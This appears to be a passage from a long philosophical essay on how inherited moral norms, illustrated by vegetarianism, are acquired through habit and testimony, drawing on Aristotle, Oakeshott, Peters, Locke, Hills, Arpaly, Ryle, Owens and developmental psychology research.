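Even a patient questioner would eventually reach a point where people have no more reasons to give. David Hume observed that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why he wants that, he will say that illness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a further reason. Anna can say that farms make animals suffer, but she might be as stuck as Beth if someone asked her what is wrong with suffering. Beth runs out of reasons sooner, but her refusal of the leather boots is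 better evidence of what she cares about than her silence when asked why.

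## The pupil raised in good habits: Aristotle, Oakeshott and Peters

Beth acts on a norm that she can't explain. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that everyone who becomes good begins this way. On his account, children do the right things for years under other people's guidance, and learn afterwards why those things are right. A well-known difficulty for this account is how such training could produce someone who thinks for herself.

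Imagine a pupil called Dora, who is six. Her vegetarian parents want her to be kind to animals, and they hope she will keep the family's diet for that reason. (The example would have surprised Aristotle, who thought animals exist for the sake of human beings.)

### Practice before understanding

In the first chapter of book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that virtues of thought come mainly from teaching, while virtues of character come from habit. People become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp, and likewise they become just by doing just things. Practising badly makes bad harpists, so learners need a teacher. Dora fills the water bowl for the neighbour's hens, lifts snails off the path and strokes the cat. On Aristotle's view she is becoming kind, as long as somebody corrects her when she squeezes the cat.

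Dora's diet gives her much less practice. A child who gets lentils every evening isn't doing anything that takes kindness, and she could easily grow up like Carol, who merely finds meat odd. The diet exercises Dora's character only when she has to give something up, as when she smells sausages at a party and says no.

Aristotle takes up a puzzle about this in chapter 4 of the same book. If people become just by doing just acts, it seems they must already be just to start. He answers that someone can write a correct sentence by luck, or because another person dictated it, without knowing any grammar. Likewise, an act is just if it is what a just person would do, but the person who does it isn't just unless she also does it as a just person would. She must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

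In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, Curzer (2002) divides these conditions into five. A virtuous person can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, wants to do them for their own sake, reliably does them, and reliably has the right feelings. Dora meets hardly any of these conditions when she fills the bowl because her father asked her to. Gandhi met more of them in his first London lodgings, since he refused meat knowingly and very firmly, but he refused it for the sake of his promise.

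Acting "for its own sake" needn't mean that Dora cares more about her own good deed than about the hens, as Hampson (2021) explains in *Fake It Till You Make It*. Aristotle's virtuous person acts because the act is "fine" (*kalon*, also translated "noble"), and a generous act may be fine because it helps someone. Dora can therefore meet the condition by filling the bowl so that the hens have something to drink.

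In book I, chapter 4, Aristotle distinguishes knowing *that* something is right from knowing *why*. A student of ethics needs to start with the first, and someone brought up well either has it already or can easily get it. He quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked the man who works everything out for himself first and the man who listens to good advice second, and called the man who does neither useless. Beth knows that she ought not to buy the boots, so Aristotle would consider her ready to learn why, and better prepared than a clever young man who knows all the arguments but has never had to act on them.

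This assumes that Beth's upbringing was a good one. A boy whose family taught him that people of lower caste are unclean also has firm starting points, and he may just as easily pick up explanations that fit them. Moving from "that" to "why" would not by itself help him see that his starting points were wrong.

### Pleasure or shame?

Practice can make Dora reliable, but it is harder to see how it could make her want to do these things for their own sake. Myles Burnyeat's essay "Aristotle on Learning to be Good" (1980) gives the most influential answer. Burnyeat thinks a child first needs someone to tell her which acts are noble and just. By doing them and enjoying them, she discovers that what she heard was true, and the judgement becomes her own, or, in his phrase, "second nature". He compares this to skiing, which people learn to enjoy by skiing. Dora fills the bowl because she has to,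 finds that she likes looking after the hens, and comes to value doing it.

Curzer doesn't think pleasure can play this role. Aristotle says that painful things stop being painful once people are used to them, but that doesn't make them pleasant. Some people, whom Aristotle calls continent, do the right thing against their own desires for years and never come to like it. Even for a virtuous person, a virtuous act isn't always pleasant. A courageous person may be wounded, and a polite person doesn't enjoy listening to a bore. When Aristotle discusses courage, he himself withdraws the general claim that exercising a virtue is pleasant, except insofar as the act achieves its end.

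Curzer's most serious objection is that Burnyeat's account is circular. A virtuous person enjoys an act because she sees it as virtuous and has chosen it for that reason. To enjoy filling the bowl in this way, Dora must already have the motive that the enjoyment was supposed to give her. If she merely likes hens, her pleasure is real, but she would have no reason to be kind to an animal she likes less.

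Curzer replaces pleasure with pain, beginning with punishment. He assembles a sequence of stages from remarks scattered through the *Ethics* and admits that the result is somewhat speculative.

| Stage | What the learner has gained | What moves her to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| The many | Nothing yet; they obey out of fear | Punishment, which they come to internalise |
| Generous-minded | Wants to do virtuous acts for their own sake | Shame at having acted badly |
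| Incontinent | Knows which acts are virtuous, but often fails to do them | Regret for what she did |
| Continent | Reliably does them | Regret for what she felt |
| Well brought up | Has the right feelings | Teaching |
| Fully virtuous | Understands why the acts are virtuous | |

The first step in the table is the hardest to believe. A child who has internalised punishment flinches at the thought of doing wrong, but this is only introjection, as with the student who is ashamed to eat meat. Curzer's account requires this shame to turn into wanting to do the right thing for its own sake, and it isn't clear why it should.

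In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani objects that Aristotle kept punishment and shame apart. He thought that laws must threaten people who respond only to penalties, but that people with good habits will listen to appeals to what is fine. Shame works on Dora because she already shares a standard with people she loves and sees that she has fallen short of it. Anyone who can feel shame in this way can also feel pride, so the same upbringing gives her pleasure as well as pain. Aristotle says little about pride. Vigani cites the Aristotle scholar Jessica Moss, who suggests that this is because the Greek words available to him all implied excess.

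This narrows the disagreement. Burnyeat needs only some pleasure that attaches to acting well, and pride would be enough even when the act itself is unpleasant. Dora may hate missing the sausages and still be pleased with herself. But pride, like shame, is partly about Dora, and if she turns down sausages in order to feel like a good girl, she hasn't yet begun to think about the pigs.

### What the learner imitates

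Aristotle observes in the *Poetics* that human beings are the most imitative of animals and learn first by imitation. But Hampson points out that he never uses the Greek word for imitation, *mimēsis*, in his account of how people become good. He says only that they do what a virtuous person would do. She thinks imitation belongs in the account anyway, because he compares becoming good to learning a craft, and people learning a craft model themselves on someone better at it.

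The imitation Hampson has in mind, which she calls emulation, involves more than copying movements. A mime artist reproduces what someone does, while a method actor tries to see things as that person sees them. If Dora emulates her mother, she has to notice what her mother attends to and ask what it would mean in her own life. In one of Hampson's examples, a child who had seen her pocket money as something to spend on herself comes to see that it could help other people. Over time, the borrowed way of seeing becomes the child's own.

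Emulation falls between imitation and internalised value, because Dora copies her mother to find out what her mother sees. The children who copied useless steps with the puzzle box were mostly doing something simpler.

Hampson argues that children can adopt a perspective they don't yet understand because the adults around them direct their attention. Dora's mother can say, "Look, the bowl's dry." But what a child learns then depends heavily on the person she emulates. If Dora's mother is vegetarian mainly to stay slim, a daughter who emulates her well will learn to see food in terms of her waist. Plato had this worry in the *Republic*, where Socrates wants the future guardians of his city to imitate only good people, because imitation that goes on long past youth settles into body, speech and mind.

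Hampson, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, also asks whether a learner must already have good motives. Some interpreters think so, arguing that acting from bad motives would only reinforce them. She argues that they misunderstand habituation, because practising virtuous actions can lead to a discovery that changes the learner's motives. She contrasts what a person can learn by acting with what she can learn by watching others. Suppose Dora carries snails off the path to please her father. When she picks one up, she feels it shrink from her rough touch, which she might never have noticed by watching someone else do it.

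This gives Burnyeat a way out of the circle. Dora can start with any motive, provided that doing the act puts her in a position to see what is good about it. But this doesn't guarantee that she will see it. Many children who feed hens to please their fathers keep doing it for that reason until they leave home.

### Oakeshott's defence of habit

For Aristotle, good habits prepare a pupil for understanding. The British political philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that the habits matter more than the understanding. His essay "The Tower of Babel" (1948) contrasts two forms of moral life. In the form he preferred, morality rests on "habits of affection and conduct" (quoted on the website Contemporary Thinkers). In the other, people apply principles or pursue ideals that they have consciously formulated.

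Laursen (2013) sets out the contrast in detail in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*. Children acquire a morality of habit as they acquire their native language, by living among people who already use it. Someone raised this way can act well without hesitating but may be unable to defend her actions with a principle. Oakeshott did not think this was a serious loss, and he would have considered Beth well educated.

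Oakeshott thought Mill was observing badly when he said that a person who follows custom makes no choice. In his view, nobody can follow a custom without adjusting it to circumstances, so customs change all the time, as languages do, without anyone planning the change. *traditions encourage openness* (2019), a blog post on the essay, quotes his remark that custom "is not blind, it is only 'blind as a bat'", and bats find their way quite well. A vegetarian family, for example, may have no theory about stock cubes, yet know when to ask what is in a soup and when to eat it without asking because the old lady next door made it specially.

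In Oakeshott's view, it is ideals that make people rigid. Someone who believes she has found the right principle has little reason to revise it and good reason to press it on others. An ideal also crowds out whatever else matters, so that people eager for justice forget charity. He thought this had happened in the Roman Empire, when old moral habits had weakened and Stoic philosophers offered ideals in their place, and again when the early Christians turned a way of living into a set of doctrines.

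This rests on Oakeshott's view of where principles come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* explains that he regarded rules as "abridgments" of customs, habits and skills. A cookery book summarises what cooks already do, and is of limited use to someone who has never cooked. Similarly, "do not cause needless suffering" summarises how kind people treat animals, and it takes experience of animals and people to judge what is needless. Oakeshott compared moral conduct to writing poetry. According to *オークショット「バベルの塔」*, a Japanese blog's commentary on the essay, he held that a poet doesn't know what he wants to say until he has said it.

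Oakeshott thought every actual morality mixes habit and reflection, and he did not want to abolish reflection. The commentary quotes him as saying that the pursuit of ideals is "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all". He thought people should get their morality from habit and use conscious thought to criticise it, and he complained that modern Europeans expect to get it from conscious thought, with habit only as a check.

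In 1959 Neal Wood, a historian of political thought, argued that tradition is the weakest part of Oakeshott's theory. If a tradition is always changing, it is hard to see how it can serve as a standard, or how anyone can tell what belongs to it. Laursen adds that Oakeshott gives no detailed advice on how people might shift the balance back towards habit.

Customs can also change without improving. MacNeil and Sherif's schoolboys kept adjusting the custom they had inherited and never reached the right answer. Food customs could adapt for centuries to suit the people who eat the food without anyone considering the pig's interests. If those interests matter, someone has to say so, and that person will probably sound like the moralist Oakeshott disliked.

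### The palace and the courtyard

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, wanted moral education to include both habit and criticism, but saw that it was hard to explain how a child gets from one to the other. In *Reason and Habit* (1974), first given as a paper in 1963, he called this "the paradox of moral education". Harðarson's *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* quotes his remark that children enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

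Peters meant more by reason than being able to give an explanation. Cuypers (2014) lists the principles that he thought make a morality rational: impartiality, the consideration of interests, freedom and respect for persons. These principles give morality its form, while a particular culture supplies much of the content. Dora's family gives her a rule against eating meat. If her education goes as Peters hoped, she will one day test that rule by asking whose interests it protects and whether it ignores anybody else's. But a small child can't follow such reasoning, and her parents can't leave her without rules until she can. They must train her in habits first, and those habits might make her less able to question what they taught her.

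The philosopher Graham Haydon has pointed out that there is no contradiction in a child with strict habits growing up to think for herself. Everyone agrees that some children do, just as babies who can't talk learn to speak. The puzzle is how it happens. It seems hard partly because of Kant's contrast between acting on one's own reason and acting under outside influence, which Aristotle didn't draw. But the puzzle doesn't depend on knowing Kant, since any parents can wonder whether their daughter will ever be able to disagree with them.

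### Saying "please"

Vigani argues that the paradox depends on mistaking habituation for mechanical conditioning, imposed from outside and finished before any teaching begins. She agrees that such conditioning couldn't produce a reflective adult, but denies that Aristotle recommended it. Aristotle says that the part of the soul that habituation trains can listen to reason and be persuaded by it. He also says that habituation should continue into adult life, so most of it must take place alongside teaching. *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* similarly argues that calling habituation "non-rational" is misleading, because it consists of activity and may develop several mental capacities at once.

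Curzer had defended a sharper separation between habituation and teaching, because Aristotle compares a student's soul to ground that someone must prepare before it can nourish seed, and farmers don't plough and sow at the same time. Vigani replies that the comparison shows only that some habituation has to come first. In the *Politics*, Aristotle wants no formal lessons before the age of five, and from five to seven he wants children to watch the lessons they will take later.

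To show how habit and thought can develop together, she describes how parents teach a toddler to say "please" and "thank you". At first the parents say the words themselves, often before the child can speak. Later they repeat the child's request with the missing word added, and the child copies them. Then they only ask, "What do you say?", and after a while a raised eyebrow is enough. Each prompt gives the child less help than the last, so the child has to work out what is missing and correct the mistake. A parent who stands waiting for a "thank you" also turns the child's attention back to the person who helped.

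Vigani compares this to the training of athletes. Expert cricketers can often tell where a ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned which parts of the bowler's movement to watch. Baseball players at Duke University practise on simulated pitches that stop earlier after every correct call. A child with good manners has also acquired habits of attention. She notices that her grandmother got up to fetch the toy, and eventually she may see that people deserve respect. Dora's parents could train her to notice a dry water bowl or a limping dog in a similar way.

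This is a good answer to anyone who thinks habits must be mindless. But Vigani adopts the psychologist Wendy Wood's definition of habit as a learned association between a cue and a response, which can continue after the reward has gone. Vigani welcomes this persistence because a virtue is supposed to be stable. Yet rats showed the same persistence when they kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted. A stable character is good only if it remains sensitive to reasons, and Wood's definition doesn't guarantee that.

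The reflection that Vigani describes is also rather limited. "What do you say?" makes a child think about whether she has followed the rule, but it doesn't prompt her to ask whether the rule is good. Parents could use the same fading prompts to teach a boy to stand up when someone of higher caste enters the room. He would learn to notice people's rank quickly and accurately, and take pride in his manners. Peters wanted the pupil to be able to reject what she had learned, but Vigani's example does more to explain how she learns to apply it intelligently.

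Manners are also an easy case because the child sees the results, such as her grandmother's smile. When Dora refuses a sausage, she can't see any effect on pigs, only the reactions of her parents and the disappointed host. Vigani accepts that one small habit leaves much unexplained, including how far other virtuous habits develop in the same way, how habituation continues in adults, and how it combines with teaching to make people act well for its own sake.

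### A habit of stopping to think

According to Harðarson, John Locke had proposed a more direct solution in the 1690s. In the second edition of his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued that people are moved to act by whatever makes them most uneasy at the time. A drunkard knows that he is ruining his health and his estate, but at the usual hour he misses his companions and his drink, so he goes to the tavern. Locke thought people could escape this condition by putting off a desire long enough to examine it. If they have the right habits, the examination produces a new uneasiness, strong enough to move them towards what they judge good.

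Few people can do this without practice, so Locke wanted parents to accustom children early to giving up what they want when there is a reason to. He thought that a child who never submits to other people's reason is unlikely to submit to her own later. He relied more on praise and shame than on beating, and called them a stock onto which parents could later graft true moral principles. He also recommended reasoning with children almost as soon as they can talk, because they like being treated as rational creatures.

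On this account, habit leads to reason because one of the habits a child learns is stopping to think. If Dora learns to pause before she grabs a biscuit and ask whether anyone else has had one, she can later pause to question a family rule. It is less certain that she will, because her parents choose when to prompt her. They may remind her to think before she eats a sausage but never before she eats an egg. She would then be thoughtful about other things but not about the rules her parents take for granted.

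### When the parent leaves the room

Psychologists have tried to measure the effects of different kinds of upbringing, which none of these philosophers did. Vigani leaves stickers and other prizes out of her account of manners, and experiments support her. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than children who had received praise or nothing. Vigani suggests that praise does no damage because a child learns from it that she has done something well and doesn't feel controlled.

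Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, studied how toddlers obey and what they do when nobody is watching. In 1995 she and Nazan Aksan reported on 103 mothers and their children, aged 26 to 41 months. The mothers asked the children to tidy up some toys and told them not to touch other, much more attractive ones. Some children took over the task eagerly and carried on without reminders, which Kochanska calls committed compliance. In situational compliance, a child cooperates but stops when the mother stops prompting.

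A mother who saw only a tidy room might not know whether her child's compliance was committed or situational. When the children were by themselves with the forbidden toys, those who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to leave the toys alone, while situational compliance did not predict this. Committed compliance was also more common where mother and child enjoyed each other's company.

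In a study published in 2001, Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray followed about a hundred children from 14 to 45 months. Children who showed more committed compliance were again more likely to keep their mother's rules when alone. At every age the children found it harder to keep up a dull task than to leave an attractive toy alone. If this holds more generally, Dora will find it easier to refuse meat than to fill the water bowl every morning, although filling the bowl gives her more practice in kindness.

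Later findings bear on the dispute about pride and shame. In a 2002 study, Kochanska used puppets to interview four-and-a-half-year-olds about whether they saw themselves as good. Those who had obeyed prohibitions wholeheartedly as toddlers tended to see themselves as more moral. Among boys only, this self-image seemed to explain part of the link between this wholehearted obedience and how they behaved when alone. That partly supports Vigani, who thinks children come to act well because they want to be consistent with who they think they are. A 2010 report found that children who had followed their parents' rules unsupervised between about two and four had fewer behaviour problems at six and a half.

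Kochanska also found that gentle discipline of fearful toddlers predicted a stronger conscience later. It made little difference for fearless toddlers, for whom a secure, responsive relationship with the mother mattered more. So learning through painful feelings, as Curzer describes, may suit some pupils better than others, and even fearful pupils seem to do best when parents use little force.

These studies observed families without changing how the parents behaved, so a child's good self-control may explain why she both tidies up cheerfully and resists a forbidden toy, whatever her mother does. The rule was also arbitrary, since touching the toys was wrong only because her mother had said no. A child who leaves them alone may have made obedience to her mother her own, much as Gandhi made his promise his own, without having any view about the toys.

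Research on how parents explain their rules comes closer to Aristotle's "why". The psychologist Martin Hoffman used the term "induction" for discipline in which parents point out how a child's behaviour affects someone else. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein reported that middle-class American twelve-year-olds tended to show more guilt about wrongdoing and more consideration for others if their mothers used induction, and less of both if their mothers relied on force and threats. They found few such links among working-class children. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that young adolescents whose parents used induction were more helpful, and that greater empathy seemed to account for this.

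The way parents explain harm may matter as well. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues had mothers record what their toddlers did after hurting someone. The children made amends more often if their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling, while calm explanations had little effect. These studies too are correlational, and considerate children may simply be easier to reason with.

Kochanska tested whether a child still follows a rule when the parent leaves, not whether the child can apply it to a case her parents never mentioned. An explanation clearly helps with new cases. If Dora's father has told her only to fill the hens' bowl, she has no reason to look at the rabbit's, but she does have one if he has told her that the hens get thirsty.

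## When a trained disposition deserves moral credit

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but recently noticed that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Alison Hills invented this example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Many philosophers are uneasy about Eleanor relying on her friend in this way, though none would mind if she trusted the same friend about whether pigs feel pain.

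People raised vegetarian usually begin by relying on the verdict of someone they trust, as Eleanor eventually does. Hardly anyone objects to this in children, but it is more troubling in an adult, because moral worth, the credit a person deserves for a right act, seems to depend on why she does it.

### Six abilities that Eleanor may lack

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains that someone who accepts a bare verdict lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because farms make animals suffer to produce food that people could do without. By Hills's definition, to understand this, Eleanor must believe the verdict, believe that this is the reason for it, and in suitable circumstances be able to do six things.

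| Ability | What Eleanor would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | See the point when her friend describes a pig farm |
| Explain the verdict in her own words | Tell her brother why she has given up ham |
| Reach the verdict from the reason | Learn what happens on farms and conclude that eating meat is wrong |
| Reach a similar verdict from a similar reason | Learn that some farmers pluck live geese and conclude that she shouldn't buy their down |
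| Find the reason, given the verdict | Work out what is wrong with eating meat when her friend has only said that it is wrong |
| Find the reason for a similar verdict | Work out what is wrong with buying the down when someone has only said that it is wrong |

We have no reason to think Eleanor couldn't follow an explanation, since her friend never offered one. She may even have all six abilities and not have used them. Hills thinks a virtuous person both has understanding and uses it.

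Some of these abilities are hard to check in a person who already knows the verdict. Eleanor was raised vegetarian, so if she reads about pig farms and concludes that eating meat is wrong, she may have reasoned from what she read or just repeated what she already believed. The goose down is a better test if nobody has told her what to think about it.

Beth's refusal of leather boots suggests that she would do well with the geese, but she would do badly whenever she had to explain herself. On Hills's account, she therefore lacks full moral understanding. This seems harsh, because half the list consists of giving explanations, and people who have reasons often fail to state them, as most of the students who condemned Julie and Mark did. Hills could answer that Beth needs to succeed only in suitable circumstances, and that being questioned by sceptical friends doesn't count as suitable.

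Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns just by hearing how. A friend can tell Eleanor the verdict, but she has to practise judging cases herself. Hills's later paper *Moral testimony* (2019) distinguishes two ways of teaching: transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. Dora's father transmits a rule if he tells her that squeezing the cat is wrong. He comes closer to propagation if he gets her to notice that the cat is struggling, because she can then see for herself what is wrong.

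### Relying on someone else's judgement

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that trusting other people about morality is no worse than trusting them about anything else. In one example, Susan's friends play pranks on a new girl at school, and Susan can't decide whether they are teasing or bullying her. She asks someone outside the group because she suspects that she is making excuses for her friends. People also ask for advice because others are better at judging certain things, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Hills discusses a similar example from the philosopher Karen Jones, about a man, Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women he knows.

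Hills tried to separate advice, which people weigh for themselves, from testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa replies that weighing advice for oneself can make things worse. If Susan distrusts her own judgement about her friends, further reflection gives her another chance to excuse them.

Sliwa thinks Eleanor goes wrong because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. She would make the same mistake if she picked one expert at random to tell her whether a disputed painting was by Monet. A woman who relies on her parents' word about meat is in a similar position, but she didn't even choose them for their good judgement. This is close to Cohen's worry about beliefs that people owe to their upbringing.

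Sliwa also imagines Eleanor as a self-conscious teenager who asks about eating meat because she wants to fit in. This Eleanor wants to know what her friends think, not whether eating meat is wrong. If she gives up meat, she is only imitating them.

Sliwa's most extreme example is Sam, who sees a drowning child and can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. It is appalling that Sam needed to ask, but since he did, phoning was better than guessing. Sliwa thinks he deserves some credit even for the call, because he wanted to get the answer right. If he deserves less than full credit for the rescue, she attributes that to his ignorance, not the advice.

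This defends Sam's phone call better than his rescue. Hills can agree that Sam was right to ask and still say that his friend, not Sam, saw why the child mattered more than the suit. *Moral testimony pessimism* defends a similar view, that relying on someone else's moral judgement is bad in one respect but may still be the right thing to do.

Julia Markovits thinks someone who acts on moral advice can deserve credit for it. She compares them to a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it. The doctor's advice is itself a good reason to take the medicine, so the patient does the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor has an expertise the patient lacks, and that Markovits has trouble explaining the corresponding difference between Eleanor's friend, who sees what is wrong with eating meat, and Eleanor, who takes the friend's word for it.

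A person who accepts a moral verdict on trust can still come to understand it. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, points out that someone who knew nothing about a moral question loses no understanding by accepting the answer, and may now find it easier to work out why it is true. Hills describes Robert Howell's view that a verdict taken on trust may leave a person's feelings and other beliefs unchanged. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong and still long for bacon. Someone raised vegetarian is more likely than Eleanor to have feelings that fit the rule but no idea what the rule is for.

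### The shopkeeper and Huckleberry Finn

Hills's account of credit draws heavily on Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. If the shopkeeper is honest because a reputation for honesty is good for business, Kant says, he does what duty requires but doesn't do it from duty, and his honesty has no moral worth.

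Kant says the same, more surprisingly, about a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. The man deserves praise and encouragement, but his act has moral worth only if he would help because it is his duty, as he might when grief has left him with no sympathy for anyone. Barbara Herman, a philosopher who defends Kant, uses an example to explain why sympathy isn't enough. If you saw someone struggling with a heavy package at the back door of an art museum late at night, sympathy might move you to help, although the person could be stealing a painting. Sympathy, like the shopkeeper's desire for profit, leads to the right act only when circumstances are favourable.

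In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant denies that virtue is merely a long-standing habit of acting well. Unless the habit comes from principles that a person has thought about and keeps reaffirming, she won't be ready for every situation or safe from new temptations. The young Gandhi's habit of avoiding meat fits this description, since it gave way to a friend's arguments.

Nomy Arpaly defends a different test in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him, so he decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't go through with it. He says the man is white and tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board.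 Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

Huck's act seems to have no moral worth on Kant's test, since he believed his duty was to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. During the journey he has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his family just as white people do, and he helps Jim because he has come to see him as a person. Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, even if Huck can't put this into words and draws the opposite conclusion when he tries to reason about it. Sliwa notes that, on accounts like Arpaly's, an act doesn't have moral worth just because someone does it believing it is right.

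A defender of Kant could say that Huck is merely fond of Jim and would have protected him just as readily if Jim had been a murderer. The novel gives some evidence that Huck's concern extends beyond his friends, since he also tries to get help for a gang of robbers stranded on a wreck. But if Arpaly's interpretation is wrong and Huck was only squeamish about a confrontation, he would deserve no credit on her account either.

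On Hills's account, Huck's act of helping Jim has no moral worth. Hills thinks an act has moral worth only if the person grasps why it is right, and Huck can't understand why helping Jim is right because he doesn't believe that it is. This counts against her view, since most readers admire Huck for what he does on the river.

Kant's test and Arpaly's can give different results for someone raised to avoid meat. The table is based on the assumption that refusing meat is right because animals suffer.

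| Why she refuses meat | Does she act from duty? (Kant) | Does she act for the reason that makes it right? (Arpaly) |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents taught her that it is wrong, and she never thinks about the animals | Yes | No |
| She can't bear what happens to the animals, though she believes that refusing is silly | No | Yes |
| Her mother would be upset | No | No |
| She believes that it is wrong because animals suffer | Yes | Yes |

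(Kant himself would have rejected the assumption. He thought people could kill animals if they did it quickly and without pain, and he opposed cruelty mainly because it dulls the sympathy that people need in dealing with each other.)

The woman in the first row passes Kant's test of motive, but he would not be fully satisfied with her because she has never examined her principle. If her parents had taught her a bad rule, she would have kept it just as faithfully. When Gandhi first ate goat meat in secret, he believed that eating meat was a duty. If pity for the goat had made him stop during that meal, he would have belonged in the second row with Huck.

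The woman in the second row may be lucky in another way. Perhaps she pities lambs but not fish, because fish have no expression she can read. If fish also suffer, she is responding to appealing faces as well as to suffering, so Arpaly need not give her full credit. Arpaly's test seems better on balance for judging inherited norms, because passing it requires some connection with what the norm is for. But it is also harder to apply, since an observer has to know what the norm is for before judging whether anyone is acting for that reason.

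### Drill, training and free habits

Kant worried that habit would fail people in new situations. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this depends on how they acquired the disposition. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he contrasts drill with training. A recruit learns to slope arms (rest a rifle on his shoulder) by repeating the same movements until they are automatic. He can't learn to read a map that way, because each piece of country is different. An instructor has to give him examples and criticise his attempts until he can judge for himself. Training includes some drill, but unlike a drilled person, a trained person keeps learning from what he does.

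Parents could drill a child to say "no, thank you" whenever somebody offers her meat. That works at a barbecue, but not with a soup whose stock might contain chicken bones. If they train her instead, by showing her how to read the label and talking about why it matters, she can deal with a soup they have never seen. Aristotle's habituation, at its best, is training in this sense. But Ryle's distinction between drill and training is about skill, and a person can use a skill for anything. Parents could train a child to spot every trace of animal fat without giving her any concern for animals.

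Ryle also thought that people don't do things on purpose when they do them purely from habit. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, disagrees. He imagines Sarah, who meets an author at a party and admits she has read his book. The author asks about a chapter she disliked. She could easily lie, and the truth will hurt him without improving his work. "I'm no liar," she thinks, and tells him tactfully that she had some reservations. She doesn't weigh the advantages of honesty and sees none in this case, but she clearly knows what she is doing and chooses to do it.

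Owens distinguishes habits like Sarah's truth-telling from automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with the tongue. Sarah acquired her habit by repeatedly choosing to tell the truth, perhaps for different reasons. Owens also distinguishes habits from policies. Suppose a man decides to run every lunchtime because he thinks it will lengthen his life. If he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, it makes no sense to carry on just because it is his policy. A habit need not depend on one original reason. Someone may acquire the habit of a daily walk by going out one day to please his parents and the next day to defy them.

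In Owens's view, Sarah acts freely because she can control whether she acts from the habit. She thinks honesty is a virtue, a trait worth having for its own sake, and she would stop acting from the habit if she came to think otherwise. Her opinion of the trait therefore matters more than her opinion of telling this particular truth.

A vegetarian at a wedding thinks "I don't eat meat" and walks past leftover beef that the caterers are about to throw away. Eating some would harm no animal and might save her buying a sandwich later. She too may be acting freely, even if she can think of nothing wrong with eating this beef, provided that she values being someone who doesn't eat meat and would reconsider if she stopped valuing it.

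Her parents chose her meals when she was small, but this matters less than one might expect, because she made her own choice later each time she turned down a sausage at a friend's house. In his notes, Owens also allows that people can acquire habits by imitation and can choose to do as those around them do. He cites Thomas Aquinas for the view that a person may start telling the truth for praise or from fear of punishment and come to tell it for its own sake. Kant, by contrast, thought that virtue had to begin with a principle adopted for the right reason.

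Acting freely is not enough for moral credit. Owens's other example is Chris, who keeps his swimming trunks on at a nudist beach because he never goes naked in public. He acts as freely as Sarah does, but few people would admire him for it. A man who stands whenever someone of higher caste enters the room may sincerely think his habit is a virtue. He too acts freely on Owens's account, but whether he deserves any credit depends on whether the habit is good and on what he values in it.

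### Four ways to test a disposition

Anna, Beth and Carol all eat the lentils at a family dinner, so an observer learns almost nothing there about their dispositions. To judge those dispositions, the observer needs situations in which people who keep the same norm for different reasons would act differently.

Unfamiliar cases are most useful when appearances suggest one answer and reasons support another. A vegetarian who cares about suffering should worry more about eggs from hens in small cages than about oysters, because the hens suffer a great deal, while an oyster has no brain and may feel nothing. A vegetarian who objects to eating flesh should worry more about the oyster, because it is flesh and eggs are not. Someone who has learned only a list of forbidden foods will check whether eggs and oysters are on it.

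As with Beth's boots, a woman's refusal to eat the eggs is weak evidence that the norm is her own if her parents banned them too. If she eats them, she may not know how the hens live. An observer should therefore tell her the facts first, without hinting at what follows from them. Even then, a right answer shows only that she can apply a reason, not that she cares about it, because a clever meat-eater could distinguish the eggs from the oysters just as well.

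**The usual cue is absent.** For someone raised vegetarian, the cue may be her mother's presence, the food at home or a green label on a packet. In 2005, Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt reported that when students moved to a new university, habits such as exercising and watching television tended to continue if the setting for each habit stayed similar. When the setting changed, the students' behaviour depended more on their intentions. Leaving home is therefore a good natural test of whether a diet depends on its setting.

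A woman who still avoids meat when alone in a foreign city is not relying on her family's supervision. But she may still feel some of the pressure, like the student who would be ashamed if she ate meat. Gandhi passed this test in London even though he wished that every Indian would eat meat. Failing it doesn't prove indifference either, because people forget things they care about when nothing reminds them. A tired traveller may not think to ask what is in the rice.

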